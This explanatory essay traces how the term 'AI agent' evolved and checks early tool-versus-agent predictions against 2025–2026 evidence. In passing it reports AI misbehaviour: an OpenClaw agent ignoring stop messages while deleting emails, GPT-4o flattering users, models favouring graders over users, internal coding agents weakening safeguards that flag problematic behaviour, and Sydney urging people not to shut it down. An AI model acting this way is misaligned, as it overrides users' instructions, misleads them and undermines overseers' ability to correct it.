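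In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an "agent mode", in which it could browse websites and carry out tasks. Karnofsky had used the same phrase in 2012, but his alternative, "tool mode", meant that the program had no instruction to execute its plan. Asking an agent to behave like a tool is less reliable than leaving out the code it would need to act, because the agent can lose the request. The programmer Simon Willison has quoted an example from February 2026, in which Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. It started deleting emails and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer.

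In June 2025, Gartner (2025), which had helped to promote the label, accused many vendors of "agent washing", or renaming chatbots, assistants and scripted automation as agents without giving them much new ability. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were "real". It also forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks.

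Gartner has published little evidence for these figures. Its press release does not list the 130 vendors or give the criteria for calling a vendor real or the method behind the forecast. The only data in it come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% cautiously and 8% not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. The attendees were not a random sample of companies, and the poll was about investment, so it can't show how many vendors are genuine or how many projects will fail. Gartner's clients could read a longer report, but the public figures are best treated as its analysts' opinion.

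The period covered by Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects has a year left. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma gave as one reason that the models of mid-2025 were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals. That may no longer be true of current models, but cost and unclear value can end a project however good the model is. Some agents have found customers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion.

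Gartner's other forecasts depend heavily on definitions. In June 2025 it expected 33% of business applications to include agentic AI by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) expected up to 40% to include "task-specific" agents by 2026, a higher share two years earlier. The second category may be broader. Gartner wrote in August that an AI assistant becomes an agent once it can specialize in a task, though it also wrote that such agents can handle complex work from beginning to end. In June, Gartner also forecast that agentic AI would make at least 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. The 0% figure makes sense only if it excludes older software, such as the trading programs in Yudkowsky's reply, that already made decisions without human approval.

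### What current definitions require

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalog of such systems, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". Among programmers, a short one from Willison is useful: "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In plain words, the program looks like this:

```
record = the user's goal
repeat:
    reply = language model's response to the record
    if reply asks to run a piece of software:
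        run it, and add the request and the result to the record
    otherwise:
        show the reply to the user and stop
```

In a coding agent, the language model only produces text, and ordinary code around it carries out the requests in that text. The first request might be to open a file, the next to change a line, and the next to run the tests. If a test fails, the code adds the error message to the record, and the model's next reply can propose a fix. This setup is close to Tallinn's "master" program of 2011, and Tallinn was right that the loop is short.

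Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents*, from December 2024, divides agentic systems into workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in some of them, and agents, in which the model decides what to do next. A workflow that reads a complaint, drafts an apology and sends it acts on the world without approval, but Anthropic would not call it an agent. Anthropic's distinction depends on who chooses the steps, while Karnofsky's depended on whether a person decides before anything happens.

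Official descriptions are looser. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a program to develop standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes them as AI "capable of autonomous actions" that should work securely on behalf of users. This again combines the two everyday meanings of "agent" and doesn't mention goals. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) quotes a description that gives examples of what agents do: work for hours, write code, manage email and shop. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, bases its account in *What agentic AI is and does* on its existing definition of an AI system. That definition already covers systems that make recommendations or decisions, and treats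 autonomy as a matter of degree.

Agents are still hard to count. Willison quoted a complaint from May 2026 that having "11 AI agents" means about as much as having 11 browser tabs. Programmers have begun to use a narrower word, "claws", for agents like OpenClaw that usually run on a personal computer, take instructions through messaging apps and can schedule their own tasks.

### Four systems, three meanings

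The table applies the main meanings to four kinds of software. In the middle column, "action" has the broad sense used in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and includes a program's choices about its own computation and learning.

| System | Agent in Karnofsky's sense (2012)? | Agent in Gwern's sense (2016)? | AI agent in the current sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No, it is the standard example of a tool | Partly, because drivers carry out its routes and change the traffic | No |
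| Scripted customer-service bot | Partly, if it can issue refunds alone, but it calculates no best action | Hardly, because programmers made its choices in advance | No, and selling it as one is agent washing |
| Chatbot that only answers | No, it is closest to a tool | Partly, if RL trained it to get certain reactions from users | No |
| Coding agent | Partly, because it acts without approval but does not score every option | Yes | Yes |

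None of the four is a complete agent in the 2012 sense. Even the coding agent does not qualify, because the loop above has no line that lists possible actions or scores them. Developers may have used rewards to train the model, but the running program does not have to calculate any. The current term therefore no longer implies a maximized utility function. Arguments from 2012 that depend on one must be separately shown to apply to a coding agent, while those about software that acts before anyone has checked its plan apply directly.

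Willison's definition does not even require an agent to act without approval. Many coding agents have a setting that makes them ask the user before running each command. The product works much like Karnofsky's tool when this setting is on, and acts by itself when it is off. It is an "AI agent" either way, so a buyer cannot tell from the label whether a product is a tool or an agent in Karnofsky's 2012 sense.

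The word "tool" has also changed meaning. In 2012 the AI was the tool and a person used it, but in "tool use" the AI is the user, and the tools are the search engines, calendars and other programs it calls. A route planner can be a tool in both senses. A driver who is shown a route can reject it. When an AI agent requests the same route to book a taxi, the planner's code is unchanged, but the taxi may set off before anyone has seen the route.

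## Which of the early predictions came true?

Few of the products that companies now sell as agents match what either side of the 2012 argument meant by the word, so their existence alone does not settle it. Five of the early predictions are specific enough to compare with events up to December 2026.

### Tools as the default

Karnofsky pictured AGI as a tool by default, and the first widely used language models looked much like one. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions and left the user to act on the answers. In April 2023, Ben West asked in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* whether anyone could judge the predictions yet, and the people who replied disagreed sharply.

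JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become useful for far more things than the tool camp expected but were "extremely non-agentic". The lack of agency surprised Addison, who had expected such general ability to require it. The commenter Habryka objected that the models were predicting humans, who are quite agentic, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade people not to shut it down. Another commenter, RobertM, thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety. He argued that a system that makes better plans than humans for changing the world is dangerous whether or not its makers let it act.

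In April 2023, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was heading toward agents by default. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in April 2028, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete", could not take long series of actions without humans, and could not learn while in use, and if this was not because people had coordinated to slow agents down. He would be wrong only if all of these conditions held, and agents already carry out long series of actions.

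The shift from chatbots to agents was quick once it started. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025. For the first few months, its own staff still used ChatGPT as their default AI tool for work, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that by mid-2026 nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, and that it had largely replaced ChatGPT there for work. The number of active Codex users had grown more than fivefold in six months, fastest among people who were not software developers.

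Johnston and colleagues found that use was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI, which is not a typical workplace. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted that the number of individual users was still small. However, about a quarter of those sampled had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

Chatbots came before agents, but this only partly confirms Karnofsky's forecast, which was about AGI, because the shift to agents came as models grew more capable. His claim about software design has held up better, since programmers can still have a person decide whether to execute a coding agent's request, as he said they could.

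### A short loop makes an agent

Tallinn had argued that a trivial program could turn a question-answering system into an agent. In March 2023, a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that did this with GPT-4. It prompted the model to split a goal into steps and then ran much the same loop as today's coding agents. Karnofsky had doubted that reasonable people would be tempted to build such a loop. RobertM noted in the 2023 discussion that even if a lab did not connect its system to the world, people on the internet would, "and quickly, too".

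AutoGPT often repeated itself or lost track of its goal, and it seldom finished anything difficult. Addison observed that the group testing GPT-4 for dangerous abilities also seemed to have had to "coax and prod" the model into showing even basic agency.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A small improvement in the model can therefore make the same agent loop far more useful, and so can an ability to notice and fix mistakes.

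Later training supplied both. RL on coding tasks rewards a model for writing code that works, often after the model has run software and read the results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Developers also used RL to train models to reason at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several benchmarks sped up at about the time that labs adopted these methods. Labs also began spending more computation on each answer in the same few months, so the timing does not show which change was responsible. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that this was because recent RL had not focused on such conditions.

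Tallinn was right about the loop. AutoGPT's failures do not count against his prediction, because he had assumed that the system inside the loop would be a full AGI. The failures do show that the loop was not enough when the model was weak.

### Economic pressure removes the human

Gwern predicted that people would stop approving each step because waiting for approval would slow the work too much. The best evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

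Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but did so by stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each action in advance. That is a form of control, but Karnofsky had meant approval in advance.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million requests that its customers' agents made to other software. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This drop fits Gwern's argument, and it happens partly because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

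In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve each action by default on most of its Claude Code plans. An automated check now blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest proceed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it made the change because users had been approving 97% of requests, many apparently by reflex.

To find out whether this mattered, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files. Willison agreed that the automated check was better than constant requests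 for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Gwern had expected firms to accept a replacement that was worse than the human in many ways. Here the replacement was better at the job, so the case for keeping the human is even weaker. But people did much better when they had something substantial to judge. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. Karnofsky's tool was meant to display plans, so his kind of review has held up better than step-by-step approval.

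AI research itself shows how strong the pressure to use agents has become. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents at the company finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

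The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher working eight hours would have to oversee nearly six hours of agent activity every hour, which leaves little time to approve individual steps. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision.

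Gwern had already declared success on military drones in 2021, writing that promises to keep humans in charge of them had collapsed within a decade, as predicted. The evidence was weaker than that claim. Gwern wrote only that fully autonomous drones "apparently may" be killing people in Libya, and that the US Department of Defense had replaced its promise of human authorization with principles such as being "traceable". A weaker promise makes autonomous strikes easier to order, but we can't infer from it how many have taken place. The evidence from software is much better, though people can undo most mistakes in that field. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample to be irreversible.

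### Agents become more intelligent

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered Gwern's argument about intelligence in 2023. He accepted that people would build agents and that humans need not always be in the loop. But he thought few methods could turn computation into intelligence better than prediction on static data. He described the pretrained model as an "intelligence forklift" that supplies most of the capability, which a light adapter then makes useful. He estimated that pretraining used 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5.

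That share has probably fallen a lot. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used almost as much computation for RL as for pretraining. This is one outsider's estimate for one model, but even if it is off by a lot, RL's share would still be far above 0.1%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. The same pattern may hold over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in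 those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

Barak's defenders can reply that RL only brings out what pretraining has already put there. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

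1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than the base models, which had only been pretrained, when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them when each had many. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had not given them new ones.

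Two replies from the same year challenged this. Wen and colleagues argued that base models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and that RL-trained models stay ahead if only sound reasoning counts. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues ran RL for much longer and on more varied problems, and their model solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. So the original result may apply mainly to short training runs. It also matters less in practice than it seems, because someone who cannot recognize the one correct answer among 256 gains nothing from it, and an agent that has to get 20 steps right in a row needs to succeed on the first try.

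The newest data fit Barak's view better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, agrees with Barak about where the intelligence comes from. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" what a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data.

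The cause of the acceleration is less clear. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. But agents may have contributed. The Rundown AI reported that, according to OpenAI researchers, Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents are improving pretraining, the method that Barak contrasted with them.

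The best current models need training in both prediction and reinforcement learning (RL), so neither man's position fits them. Gwern was right that learning by trial and error would add a great deal, and Barak was right that it would build on a predictor. But o3's higher score is not evidence that an AI must act without approval to be intelligent, since a model trained with RL can still be limited to answering questions.

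### Advice is not safe merely because it is advice

Yudkowsky warned that an AI rewarded for its users' happiness would have a reason to tell them the wrong things. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Training for the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like praise, so training that rewarded their approval produced more of it, without the model needing a plan to manipulate anyone.

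An AI can also learn to please whatever is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The conflict was artificial, and safety training might have changed the result, but the experiment suggests that more RL can widen the gap between what a model is asked to do and what it tries to do.

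These cases support Yudkowsky's warning, but Karnofsky had claimed only that tools were "much safer than agents", and agents have done more harmful things than flattering users. EconoTimes reported that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described harmful actions that an agent took during one of the institute's tests.

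People can also use one kind of AI advice without trusting the AI to be honest or careful. When an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program checks every step. OpenAI included formal versions of many proofs when it released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker is designed to reject, had undermined an argument.

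A person can rely on a checked proof that is too long for anyone to read, which answers part of Yudkowsky's objection that humans cannot check a superhuman planner's work. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning. A proof about a protein would also be only as good as the model of chemistry behind it, so experiments would still be needed to test whether the molecule folds as predicted in a patient's body.
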